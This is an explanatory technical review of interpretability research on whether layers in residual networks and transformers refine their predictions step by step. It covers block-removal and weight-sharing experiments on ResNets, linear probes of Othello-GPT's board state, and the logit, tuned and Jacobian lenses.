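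Removing single blocks from the trained networks gave a matching result. Removing one of the first few blocks, especially the first, made the accuracy of the single-representation and average-pooling networks collapse. Most of the later blocks could be removed individually with very little effect. ResNet-110 and the wide network had no block whose removal caused such a collapse, as Veit and colleagues had already found for a network like ResNet-110.

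In a third test, Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the classifier after each block of the last stage. Accuracy rose very gradually from block to block in all four networks, as expected if the blocks refine the prediction. The 24-layer vision transformer of Wang and colleagues did not show this pattern. The comparison is not quite fair, because in three of the four networks the last stage follows earlier blocks that have already done much of the processing.

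Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that the early blocks of a residual network learn new representations and the later blocks refine existing ones. If the network has learned convolutions between its stages, these do most of this learning, and nearly all the blocks can refine. If it has none, the first blocks have to change the representation. This agrees well with Greff and colleagues' proposal that the level of abstraction changes between stages, and it adds that a stage's first blocks can make that change when no other layer does.

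The evidence for this division is good but indirect. Jastrzębski and colleagues say that a large change is at most a necessary condition for learning a new representation. A first block could also produce a long output because the convolution before it produces a short one. The four networks also differ in width and depth, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the layers between stages.

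A block can also compute a new feature while changing the representation only slightly. Suppose a late block detects wheels for the first time and adds a short vector in the direction that the classifier uses for "automobile". On a picture of a car, the vector lowers the loss, has a negative cosine with the gradient and is small relative to the representation, so the block passes all the tests for refinement even though the feature is new.

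Judging by the size measurements, the first-order term is likely to be a good approximation in the later blocks, where the changes are small. For a first block whose output is twice as long as its input, it may be as far off as it was for F = (4, 3).

### Borderline images and a block repeated 20 times

If the late blocks make only small corrections, they should change only predictions that were already close. Jastrzębski and colleagues called an image borderline if a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. They followed such images through the last five blocks of ResNet-110. Overall accuracy barely changed over these blocks, but the next block corrected a substantial share of the borderline images.

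The loss on the training images fell after each of the five blocks, but the loss on the test images rose after the last one. By Jastrzębski and colleagues' definition, the final block therefore made the predictions on new images worse on average. They report that the gains on borderline images came with a higher loss on images that the network already classified correctly.

An iterative method should also keep working if it runs for longer. To test this, Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of ResNet-110 another 20 times. At first the activations exploded, so the team scaled down the block's output at each repetition. With this scaling, the cosine stayed negative for all 20 extra steps instead of only the first two. The training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, and accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%.

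That last gain is tiny in absolute terms. On average, about 51 of the 10,000 test images were borderline, and the number of those classified correctly rose from about 22 to 27. Jastrzębski and colleagues averaged over four runs, which makes the result a little more reliable. Meanwhile, the loss on the whole test set went up.

The test loss can rise even when the average cosine is negative, probably because the network pushes towards its own guess without seeing the label. On nearly all training images that guess is correct, so pushing further towards it lowers the loss. On a test image with a confident wrong guess, the same push raises the loss, sometimes by a lot. A few such images can dominate the average loss but have little effect on the average cosine.

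Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, set a stricter standard, that an iterative method must converge, so further steps should leave the estimate close to the answer. They first trained small residual networks to recover two numbers after a fixed multiplication. The networks approached the right answer smoothly, block by block, but running the last block again moved them past it at the same speed, even when the blocks shared weights. Lippl and colleagues then tested six residual networks with 48 blocks each on CIFAR-10. Every stage approached its final estimate smoothly, but they conclude that standard training on image tasks does not produce iterative methods in their sense.

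*Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) found a geometry in trained image classifiers that fits this overshooting. For a given image, the vectors after successive blocks lay roughly on a straight line at equal distances. An estimate that closes part of the remaining gap at each step would take shorter and shorter steps. Li and Papyan approximated each block by a linear map and measured the largest factor by which the map stretches a vector. In the later blocks, this factor was close to 1/i for block i. Equal steps require this factor because if the vector at block i is i times some step v, the block has to produce one more v from an input i times as long.

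This pattern disappeared when Li and Papyan trained networks without skip connections. It may also be weaker in ordinary networks, because they used unusually strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which they say strengthens the pattern. They compare the network to a set of conveyor belts, one for each class, and suggest that most mistakes happen when an image gets onto the wrong belt in the first few layers. Later blocks would then carry it further in the wrong direction, which would also explain why repeating the last block raised the test loss.

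A block can keep lowering the loss without converging on an answer. In the worked example, L keeps falling as the score w·h grows and never reaches a minimum, so a block that adds the same vector each time it runs keeps lowering the loss on every correctly classified image.

### Sharing weights between blocks

If the later blocks of a stage all make the same kind of correction, a single block applied repeatedly should be able to replace them. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this by training a version of ResNet-110 in which the blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage shared the same weights. This cut the number of parameters to about a third, roughly as many as in an ordinary 38-layer network.

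The first attempt failed. The shared network fitted the training images about as well as ResNet-38 but did worse on the validation images. It also fitted the training images less well than the unshared ResNet-110. Jastrzębski and colleagues traced this to the start of training. Repeatedly applying the same randomly initialized block amplifies the same directions, so the activations and gradients explode. The gradients were far larger in the first stage than in the last, which suggests that the early layers dominated the learning and caused the overfitting.

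The repair concerned batch normalization. Besides the averages and standard deviations that it uses to recentre and rescale activations, this layer has a learned scale and a learned shift. In the naive version, all repetitions of a block shared these values, although the activations are distributed differently at each repetition. Jastrzębski and colleagues gave every repetition its own averages, standard deviations, scales and shifts, and started the scales at 0.1 to keep the early updates small. All of these changes helped, and separating the averages and standard deviations mattered most. The test errors after the repair were:

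| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38, unshared | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| ResNet-110, shared | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| ResNet-182, shared | 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| ResNet-110, unshared | 1.7 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

With the same number of parameters, repeating blocks improved results by about 0.3 to 0.4 points at best. More repetitions helped on CIFAR-100 but hurt on CIFAR-10. The unshared ResNet-110 was clearly better, particularly on CIFAR-100, so using different weights in each block seems to help. Even in the shared network, repetitions of a block are not quite identical, since each has its own normalization. Still, the shared network showed similar trends in cosine, output size and accuracy after each block, so a network can refine its predictions gradually with mostly the same weights at each step.

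Lippl and colleagues varied the amount of weight sharing continuously by making the weight updates of different blocks more or less alike during training. More sharing made the networks more iterative by their measures, but it did not improve accuracy or reduce the number of training images needed. They then forced convergence by limiting how strongly each block's output could respond to changes in its input. This lowered accuracy, and they infer that ordinary residual networks perform well partly because they are free not to converge. Sharing weights in the limited networks did not hurt performance further. They tested only image classification, including images of overlapping digits, so it remains open whether iteration helps on other tasks, such as those for which later researchers built transformers that repeat their layers.

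## Reading the board at each layer with linear probes

In an image classifier, nobody knows the correct value of an intermediate feature, so the experiments described so far had to rely on the loss or on the network's own final output. In Othello, the moves determine the board, so researchers can score each layer's estimate of every square. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes recover the board more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones, which they count as evidence that the layers refine the same features.

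### Training a probe on 64 squares

A probe for the whole board has one vector of 512 weights for each of the three labels on each of the 64 squares, or 98,304 weights in total. Suppose that after "C4, C3" the probe's scores for D4 are 1 for MINE, 3 for YOURS and −1 for EMPTY. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.117, 0.867 and 0.016. The correct label is YOURS, so the loss for this square is −log 0.867 = 0.143.

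Training lowers the average loss over all squares and many positions. For a single example, gradient descent changes the weight vector w of each label by

Δw = η (y − p) h

Here h is the vector of activations, p is the label's predicted probability, y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and η is a small step size. In the example, the YOURS vector changes by 0.133ηh, the MINE vector by −0.117ηh and the EMPTY vector by −0.016ηh. After updates on many positions, each vector points towards the activations that occur with its label and away from those that occur with other labels.

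Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games for training, but their probes converged after about 100,000 samples. They used 512 games to decide when to stop training and another 1,000 to test the probes.

### Why black and white needed a nonlinear probe

Li and colleagues labelled the squares black, white or empty, and linear probes did poorly with these labels. The lowest error at any layer was 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they got from a network with random weights. They then gave the probe a hidden layer:

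p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ h))

With this probe, the error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form.

A more powerful probe is harder to interpret because it may compute a feature itself instead of finding it in the activations, as Nanda warns in the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. In the extreme case, it could extract the moves and work out the board from scratch. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe probably did not do this, because its error on the random network never fell below 25%.

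Nanda and colleagues went back to a linear probe and changed the labels. To see why this helps, let s be 1 if a disc is MINE and −1 if it is YOURS, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black if s × t = 1 and white if s × t = −1. The pairs (s, t) for black discs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for white discs are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour from s and t even if the activations contain both. Two ReLU units are enough, since

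ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t)

equals 2 for black discs and 0 for white ones. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe may have worked by combining a linear board with whose turn it was.

The relative labels also suit the rules of the game. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, point out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. With absolute colours, the network would need one version of the rule for Black and another for White. Both groups found attention heads that attend to every other move, and so follow only one player's moves.

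### The scores layer by layer

The table gives Nanda and colleagues' results in percent, with the paper's layer labels. All columns except the last show the share of squares that a probe classified correctly.

| Layer label | MINE/YOURS/EMPTY, linear | Black/white/EMPTY, linear | Black/white/EMPTY, nonlinear | Random network, linear | FLIPPED, linear (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | 90.9 | 62.2 | – | 37.0 | 74.8 |
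| x¹ | 94.8 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 35.1 | 85.8 |
| x² | 97.2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 33.9 | 91.6 |
| x³ | 98.3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 35.5 | 94.8 |
| x⁴ | 99.0 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 34.8 | 96.4 |
| x⁵ | 99.4 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 34.7 | 97.1 |
| x⁶ | 99.6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 34.4 | 96.8 |
| x⁷ | 99.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 34.5 | 96.3 |

The linear probe's accuracy rises to 99.6% with relative labels but stays near 75% with absolute colours. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score about 76%. The probe trained on absolute colours may therefore have learned little more than which squares are empty.

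The random network is a poor baseline here. Its probe accuracy of 35% in the table is close to random guessing among three labels, and a probe that always predicts EMPTY would score about 53%. Li and colleagues' linear probes scored 71% to 73% on a random network with black-and-white labels, which is probably a fairer figure to compare with 99.6%.

The last column is for a different probe, which identifies the discs that the latest move flipped. Most squares do not change on a given move, so a probe that always answered "not flipped" would have high accuracy and be useless. Nanda and colleagues therefore report the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of reported flips that are real) with recall R (the share of real flips that the probe finds):

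F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

FLIPPED is the difference between the previous board and the current one. A program would keep a board in memory and apply these differences one after another. Nanda and colleagues did not expect to find FLIPPED in a transformer, which cannot loop over the moves in this way. However, the fourth layer at one move can attend to what the first three layers computed at earlier moves, so the network can still reuse partial results.

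### Empty squares after one attention sublayer

The network finds the empty squares almost immediately. Each token names a square, and a square never becomes empty again after a move there. The network therefore only has to collect the moves so far, which a single attention sublayer can do. For a move m, a head adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at later positions:

PLAYED(m) = E(m) V O

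E(m) is the embedding of the move, and V and O are two of the head's weight matrices. If EMPTY just means "not played", the probe's EMPTY vector for a square should point in the opposite direction to PLAYED for the same square. Nanda and colleagues compared these vectors for the first-layer heads. Using the best-matching head for each square, the average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862. For random vectors of the same dimension, its magnitude is typically about 0.035.

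They also trained a probe to tell empty squares from occupied ones. It classified 76.8% of squares correctly before the first attention sublayer and 98.9% directly after it, before the first feed-forward sublayer. In another test, they compared games that included the move A4 with games with a different move in its place. Some heads signalled an occupied A4 only if the player to move had played there, and others only if the opponent had.

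### Which layer each score belongs to

Nanda and colleagues number the layers from x⁰ to x⁷ in their probe results but from x¹ to x⁸ in their results for the unembedding. They define x⁰ as the embedding, the vector before the first block. But x⁰ cannot be the embedding in the MINE/YOURS results, because the embedding contains only the latest move and its number in the game, which is too little to give the colours of all the other discs. A score of 90.9% at the embedding would also be hard to reconcile with 76.8% for the easier question of whether a square is empty, since every correct MINE/YOURS/EMPTY answer is also correct about that.

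Two other sets of results are consistent with x⁰ being the output of the first block. Hazineh and colleagues trained their own 8-layer network and report accuracies of 90.8%, 94.8%, 97.1%, 98.3%, 99.1%, 99.5%, 99.5% and 99.5% after layers 1 to 8. Each is within 0.1 percentage points of the corresponding figure for x⁰ to x⁷. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used a version of Li and colleagues' network and found accuracies of 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% after the last three blocks, which match the figures for x⁵, x⁶ and x⁷.

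The black-and-white columns seem to follow the stated definition. The linear score of 62.2% at x⁰ is about what Nanda and colleagues got by guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game (61.8%), as expected from the embedding. The nonlinear score of 88.6% at x¹ agrees with Li and colleagues' error of 11.3% after the first layer. Scores in the same row of the table are therefore probably one block apart. After the first block, the new labels raise the linear score from 74.8% to 90.9%. These are inferences from the numbers, not the code, and they do not settle where the FLIPPED column starts.

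If 90.9% is the score after the first block, the network has already identified nearly all the empty squares by then, and most of the remaining errors are in colour. About half of the squares hold a disc, so the probe gets the colour wrong for roughly one disc in six. After the seventh block, it gets fewer than one in a hundred wrong. The scores in the MINE/YOURS column rise almost entirely because the probe classifies colours more accurately.

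### How much the list of moves gives away

A probe can also score well on information that needs hardly any computation. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the board can be predicted without working out any flips. The simplest description, the square and the move number, gave 62% accuracy. Adding whether the square was among the last four moves, and its distance from the latest one, raised this to 66%. The richest description also included whether anyone had played on the square, which player, and how many moves ago. That information describes the board as it would be if no disc ever flipped.

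Garg trained linear probes on this last description, on the network's activations, and on both together:

| Input to the linear probe | MINE/YOURS/EMPTY | Black/white/EMPTY |
|---|---|---|
| Disc placement without flips | 80.8% | 76.8% |
| Activations | 98.6% | 74.5% |
| Both | 98.9% | 76.7% |

With absolute colours, the activations add nothing to disc placement, so an accuracy of 75% is no evidence that the network represents the board. With relative labels, the activations close about 93% of the gap between placement and a perfect score:

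(98.6 − 80.8) / (100 − 80.8) = 0.93

Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white reached 89% accuracy, which closes only 45% of the gap between the best nonlinear prediction from placement and perfect accuracy. Li and colleagues got over 98% with the same kind of probe, but Garg used far less training data (about 4,700 positions per square) and treats the resulting scores as lower bounds.

The result depends on the choice of description. Garg points out that a description that approximated flips with rules of thumb would predict more of the board and leave less to attribute to the network. Garg also tested only one layer for each set of labels, but the result can be roughly compared with Nanda and colleagues' scores. Placement gives the right colour for 65% of discs, while their probe after the first block is right for about five in six, so the first block already contributes some information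 about flips.

Cao and colleagues tested flips more directly. They collected 1,000 positions with two legal moves, one that flips exactly one disc and another that leaves that disc alone. For each move, they calculated the probe's score for MINE minus its score for YOURS on that disc. The results for the two moves differed by 14.0 on average, enough to change the odds by a factor of about a million. Their probe was also more compact than a standard linear probe, with only 56,582 weights, and it used the same few numbers to represent the colours on every square. Its accuracy was 99.20%, compared with 99.37% for the standard probe.

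To test whether the network uses the board to choose its moves, researchers have edited the activations along the probe's directions.

### What an accuracy per square hides

An accuracy of 90.9% means almost six wrong squares on an average board. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 64 squares right would be 0.909⁶⁴, or about 0.2%. At 99% accuracy it would be 53%, and at 99.6% it would be 77%. So an improvement of 0.6 points late in the network can matter a lot if a later step needs the whole board.

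Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a capture that the network misses can leave a whole row of discs in the wrong colour. At a given accuracy, clustered errors leave more boards entirely correct than independent errors would. At 99.6% accuracy, a board has 0.26 wrong squares on average, so if errors always came in pairs, only 13% of boards would contain an error.

Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy also drops towards the end of the game, and that in a growing share of late positions no layer has all 64 squares right. Some of these errors may come from the labels. Nanda and colleagues define MINE by whether the move number is odd or even, but a forfeited turn adds no token to the move list, so the labels are reversed after a forfeit. In Garg's test, the network's top guess was still legal in 98.67% of positions after a forfeit, compared with 99.94% overall. Cao and colleagues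 avoid the labelling problem by replaying each game to find out whose turn it is.

Even with a nearly correct board, the network can still make illegal moves. When Cao and colleagues sampled 1,000 games from the network's predictions, 115 contained an illegal move.

They also trained linear probes on the activations after the sixth block to judge whether the latest move was legal. Half of the test moves were illegal, and the probe classified 89% of the test moves correctly. With separate labels for three kinds of violation (playing on an occupied square, enclosing no disc, and making a move that only the opponent could make), accuracy was 78%, where guessing would give 25%. The probe did worst on occupied squares, even though the network finds the empty squares early. By the time the probe is applied, the network has already processed the illegal move, so the square counts as played whether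 or not it was occupied before. The PLAYED signal alone may not show that the square was played twice.

### Whether rising accuracy means refinement

The probe's error is 9.1% at the first block and falls to 5.2%, 2.8%, 1.7%, 1.0%, 0.6% and 0.4% over the next six. Each block after the first removes between a third and a half of the remaining errors. Accuracy would rise this way if every block closed part of the gap between its estimate and the true board.

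However, a network that determines each disc's state in a single block could produce the same curve. Take the direction d for "D4 is MINE" again, and suppose D4 is indeed MINE. After four successive blocks, the score h·d might be −1, 0.5, 2 and 3 in a network that refines its estimate, and −1, −1, 3 and 3 in a network that determines D4 in one block. If different discs are determined at different blocks, perhaps because some have flipped more often than others, the average over many discs rises smoothly in both networks. The probe has no label for a disc whose state the network has not yet determined, so it often misclassifies that disc. Following the scores of individual discs from block to block would distinguish the two cases, but average accuracy does not.

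Some evidence supports single steps. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that found a neuron in an early feed-forward sublayer that activates after a particular capture and flips the disc in the board representation. They also cite a study that found neurons for the enclosing rule concentrated in layers 5 and 6. But several such neurons could act on the same disc at different layers, which would look more like refinement.

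Each layer has its own probe, so the accuracies alone don't show whether the layers share a code. To check this, Nanda and colleagues calculated the cosines between the weight vectors of different layers' probes, averaged over all squares and labels, and report that the probes have similar directions. This supports refinement better than the accuracies do, because it suggests that later blocks add to the same features.

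The average has two weaknesses. It includes EMPTY, which the network computes at the start and has no obvious need to update. The weight vectors are also not unique, because adding the same vector to all three labels of a square leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparing the difference between the MINE and YOURS vectors would avoid both problems. Even then, a perfect match would only show that the layers use the same code, not that they correct each other's errors.

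Accuracy also stops rising before the end of the network. The FLIPPED score falls from 97.1 to 96.3 over the last two layers, and the error of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe for black and white rises from 1.7% after the seventh layer to 4.6% after the eighth. The MINE/YOURS probe is still at 99.5% after the eighth layer, so the last block probably obscures whose turn it is rather than the board. In the network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games, the nonlinear probe's error was lowest after the fourth layer, at 9.4%, and rose to 12.4% by the eighth, which suggests that not every block refines the board.

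### Smaller networks and other features

Hazineh and colleagues also trained Othello networks with fewer layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted a legal move about 95% of the time. The probe's accuracy after the first layer was similar in networks with one, four and eight layers, so the first block computes about as good a board whether or not later blocks improve it.

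In layer 4 of the 8-layer network, 99% of the attention heads' activity fits a pattern of following one player's moves, compared with 27% in layer 8. The early heads attend to moves from the whole game, while later ones concentrate on recent moves. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the board is largely complete by layer 5. If the layers draw on different moves, they are probably not all repeating the same calculation, although they could still be using different information to correct the same estimate.

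A linear probe can only find features that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and reconstructs x from that list. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets how strongly the method favours lists with few active features. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained both linear probes and sparse autoencoders on an 8-layer Othello network. The accuracy of their probes rose with depth, as in the other studies, but the autoencoders gave a less uniform picture. In layer 1, the features that best predicted a square's state were mostly about corners and edges. In layers 2 and 4, more of them concerned the central squares, where discs flip often.

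Du and colleagues also looked for features that predict which discs are stable, meaning they can never flip again. These features were most common in layers 2 to 4 and rare elsewhere. If the network computes stability in those layers and then discards it, stability would be a new, temporary feature rather than an estimate that keeps improving.

The evidence for this is weak. The features varied between training runs, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may detect edges and corners instead. Their definition of stability also ignores colour, so any disc on an edge counts as stable if it is next to a stable disc. With a white disc on A1, a black disc on B1 and an empty C1, White can play C1 and flip B1, even though B1 is stable under the definition.

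Autoencoders can also help detect illegal moves. Cao and colleagues tried to do this without labels, using the distance between activations at successive moves. Their method ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, and 75% of the time when they measured the distance between an autoencoder's features instead. But an autoencoder's failure to find a feature is weak evidence that the network lacks it. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT, even though linear probes recover nearly the whole board.

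## Reading the next move at each layer with the unembedding

Nanda and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each layer to read the board state. They read the next move with the logit lens, which applies the same unembedding to every layer.

### Removing the later layers

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Applied to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it gave predictions that approached the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. For the vector h(i) after i blocks, the lens computes

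LogitLens(h(i)) = U norm(h(i))

Here U is the unembedding and norm is the network's final normalisation, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry.

GPT-style transformers such as Othello-GPT normalise the input to each sublayer but leave the running total alone until the end. Their output can therefore be written as

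logits = U norm(h(i) + F(h(i)) + F(h(i+1)) + … + F(h(L−1)))

Setting every F in this formula to zero leaves U norm(h(i)), which is the logit lens. The reading at layer i is exactly what the network would output with all later layers deleted, so the lens is an extreme version of the deletion experiments on image classifiers. In an older transformer design that normalises the total after every addition, the reading differs from that output because the later normalisations would still act on the vector after the deletion.

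### How the scores add up

Without the normalisation, the logits would be a sum with one term per block. Dividing by σ complicates this, because σ depends on the whole vector. Researchers can recover the sum by fixing σ at its value for the final vector. The other steps are linear apart from constant shifts, so each block then adds a definite amount to each move's score.

Suppose Black is to move after "C4, C3", and the scores at some layer are 1.0 for C5, 0.8 for D3 and 0.2 for E3. Only D3 is legal, since C5 and E3 would be legal only for White. The softmax over these three moves gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, so the top move is illegal. The next layer adds 0.2, 0.9 and −0.5 to the scores, and the probabilities become 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, which puts D3 on top. C5's probability fell even though its score rose, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.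 D3 gained 0.7 more than C5, which multiplies the odds of D3 against C5 by e^0.7, or about 2.

The lens uses each layer's own value of σ. Suppose a layer adds a long vector that the unembedding maps to zero, and this doubles σ. Ignoring the learned shift, the scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the probabilities become 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. The prediction looks less confident even though the layer added no evidence about any move. The order of the moves stays the same, so a measure based on the top move is safer here than one based on probabilities.

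### Othello-GPT's top move at each layer

On their 1,000 test games, Nanda and colleagues applied the unembedding after each of the eight blocks and measured how often the top move was wrong.

| After block | Wrong top moves | Share of the previous errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | – |
| 2 | 15.2% | 29% |
| 3 | 11.2% | 26% |
| 4 | 7.9% | 29% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 38% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 69% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 73% |
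| 8 | 0.1% | 75% |

Nanda and colleagues do not define their "top-1 error rate" further, but it is almost certainly how often the network's top move is illegal. The players in these games choose at random, so no network could predict the actual next move 99.9% of the time. As a baseline, the researchers applied the same unembedding to a network with random weights, and its top move was wrong 85.6% of the time. Picking a move at random would give the same rate if 8 or 9 of the 60 moves were legal on average.

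The error falls at every layer, and Nanda and colleagues count this as further evidence of iterative refinement. Taken as an ablation, the result is easy to interpret: without its last three blocks, Othello-GPT would still choose a legal move about 95% of the time. (Their description mentions only the unembedding, not the final normalisation. Dividing by σ cannot change the top move, but the other steps of the normalisation can.)

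Blocks 2 to 5 each remove between a quarter and two fifths of the remaining errors, while the last three blocks each remove around 70%. The board probes showed no such acceleration at the end.

### Better information or a change of format

Training fits the unembedding only to the last layer's output. If the error falls across layers, later layers may therefore have better information about the legal moves, or they may have the same information in a form closer to the last layer's.

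A move's score could rise from layer to layer entirely because the blocks change the form of information that was already there. Suppose a vector of two numbers is (1, 0) if D3 is legal and (−1, 0) if it is not, and the unembedding takes D3's score from the second number. Three blocks then rotate the vector by 30 degrees each. If D3 is legal, its score rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.87 and 1, which looks like growing confidence. But a probe trained on the original vector would already identify whether D3 is legal every time.

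The first block of Othello-GPT probably carries more information about legal moves than the logit lens extracts. It reaches only 78.5% when read through the unembedding, whereas the one-layer network of Hazineh and colleagues chose a legal move about 95% of the time. The board was only about as easy to recover from that network's layer as from the first layer of their deeper networks. The comparison isn't decisive, because a one-block network has to produce the moves in that block, while Othello-GPT has eight blocks and can leave that work for later ones.

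Format is unlikely to explain the whole fall either. After the first block, the board probe gets the colour of about one disc in six wrong, and which moves are legal depends on those colours. So at least the information that a linear map can extract improves over the early layers. If the probe scores line up with the blocks as they seem to, the share of wrong squares later falls only from 1.0% after block 5 to 0.5% after block 8, while the share of wrong top moves falls from 4.9% to 0.1%. A more accurate board representation can hardly account for that drop in wrong moves. The last blocks must be working out moves from a nearly finished board representation, converting moves into the output format, or both. Experiments that edit the board representation can test whether the network derives its moves from it.

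The logit lens fails on some language models. Belrose and colleagues show an example in which it gives no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even with an extension that keeps the model's last layer. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction is often the token the model has just received instead of a plausible next one.

The readings can also be biased, meaning that they give some tokens too much or too little probability on average over many texts. Belrose and colleagues measure this with the KL divergence,

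D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

which is zero if the distributions p and q are equal. In the three-move example, the prediction before the layer is 0.16 bits away from the prediction after it. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average reading was 4 to 5 bits away from the average final prediction. The average predictions of the smallest and largest models in the Pythia family that they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

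A bias of this size makes it hard to treat the readings as successive estimates, because a rational estimate should not change in a predictable direction. If the readings at one layer give commas too little probability in every text, a later rise in a comma's probability partly corrects that bias and need not reflect anything the later layers found in the particular text.

### A lens with a learned correction

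Belrose and colleagues attribute the failures to two properties of trained transformers. The outputs of the later layers may not average to zero, so deleting them removes a constant that the network relies on. The code for a feature may also change gradually with depth. The tuned lens corrects for both by adding a learned matrix A(i) and a learned vector b(i) for each layer:

TunedLens(h(i)) = U norm(A(i) h(i) + b(i))

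Training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts A(i) and b(i) to minimise the average of D(p‖q), where p is the model's final prediction and q is the lens's prediction from layer i. A(i) starts as the identity, so the lens starts close to the ordinary logit lens. In the rotation example, A(i) would learn to apply the remaining rotation, and the score of D3 would be correct at every layer. Because the training target is the model's final prediction and not the true next token, training does not reward the lens for learning anything about the text that the model has not learned.

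Belrose and colleagues tested the method on language models with up to 20 billion parameters. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, it had much less bias than the logit lens and lower perplexity at every depth. It also produced usable predictions from models such as BLOOM, which shows that their layers held information about the next token even though the logit lens gave nonsense. Perplexity still tended to fall from layer to layer with the correction, so a linear change of format does not account for all of the improvement in these models.

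They also applied the lens trained on one layer to the vectors of another. In Pythia 12B this raised the loss only slightly if the layers were close together. The loss rose more for pairs of layers whose activations varied in different ways (a rank correlation of −0.78 between the increase and similarity). Neighbouring layers thus encode information in mostly the same way, as refinement requires, and the similarity falls with distance. The encoding did not change entirely smoothly, since an early layer introduced two vector entries with very large values, and lenses trained on later layers did worse on the layers before it.

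### Do the lens and the model use the same directions?

A trained lens might rely on patterns in the activations that the model never uses. To check this, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions in the residual stream that most influence the tuned lens's prediction. They measured a direction's influence by replacing each vector's component along it with the average component over the data and calculating how much the prediction changed. After finding the most influential direction, they repeatedly searched for the next most influential one at right angles to all those already found. They then erased the same directions in the model itself and let the remaining layers run.

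At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model's output. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the output.

A direction could still push the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction towards different tokens. To test this, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions in Pythia 160M, replaced the vector's components along them with those from an unrelated text, and compared how the probabilities changed in the lens and in the final output. The changes were more similar in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

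These tests show that the lens uses information that the model also uses, but not that the layer already contains a prediction. Suppose a layer represents "D4 is YOURS" and "D5 is MINE" but has not yet computed whether D3 is legal. A tuned lens can learn that D3 is usually legal when both statements hold, and give it a high score. Erasing "D4 is YOURS" would then lower D3's score in the lens's prediction. It would also lower D3's score in the model's output, because later layers use that fact to compute whether D3 is legal. The lens would pass both tests even though it had inferred D3's legality itself.

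### Skipping the intermediate steps

Evidence that this happens in language models comes from researchers at Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with a new method, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it gives the change in each entry of the final vector per small change in each entry of an earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 texts, and over the effects on the current position and all later ones:

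J(i) = average of ∂h(L)/∂h(i)

JacobianLens(h(i)) = U norm(J(i) h(i))

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J(i) is the identity. Both J(i) and the tuned lens's A(i) translate an early vector into the output format, but A(i) is trained to make the result resemble the final prediction, whereas J(i) measures how a change in the early vector affects the output. The Jacobian lens therefore lists words that the early vector makes the model more likely to produce, either next or later.

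The lenses give different results on a question that the model answers by way of the planet Mars. The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red", but only word fragments before depth 58 (on a scale from 0 to 100). The tuned lens gives "red" from depth 38 onwards. Someone using only the tuned lens would conclude that the model reached its answer early and then assigned it more probability, as refinement predicts, but the model seems to have gone through distinct steps.

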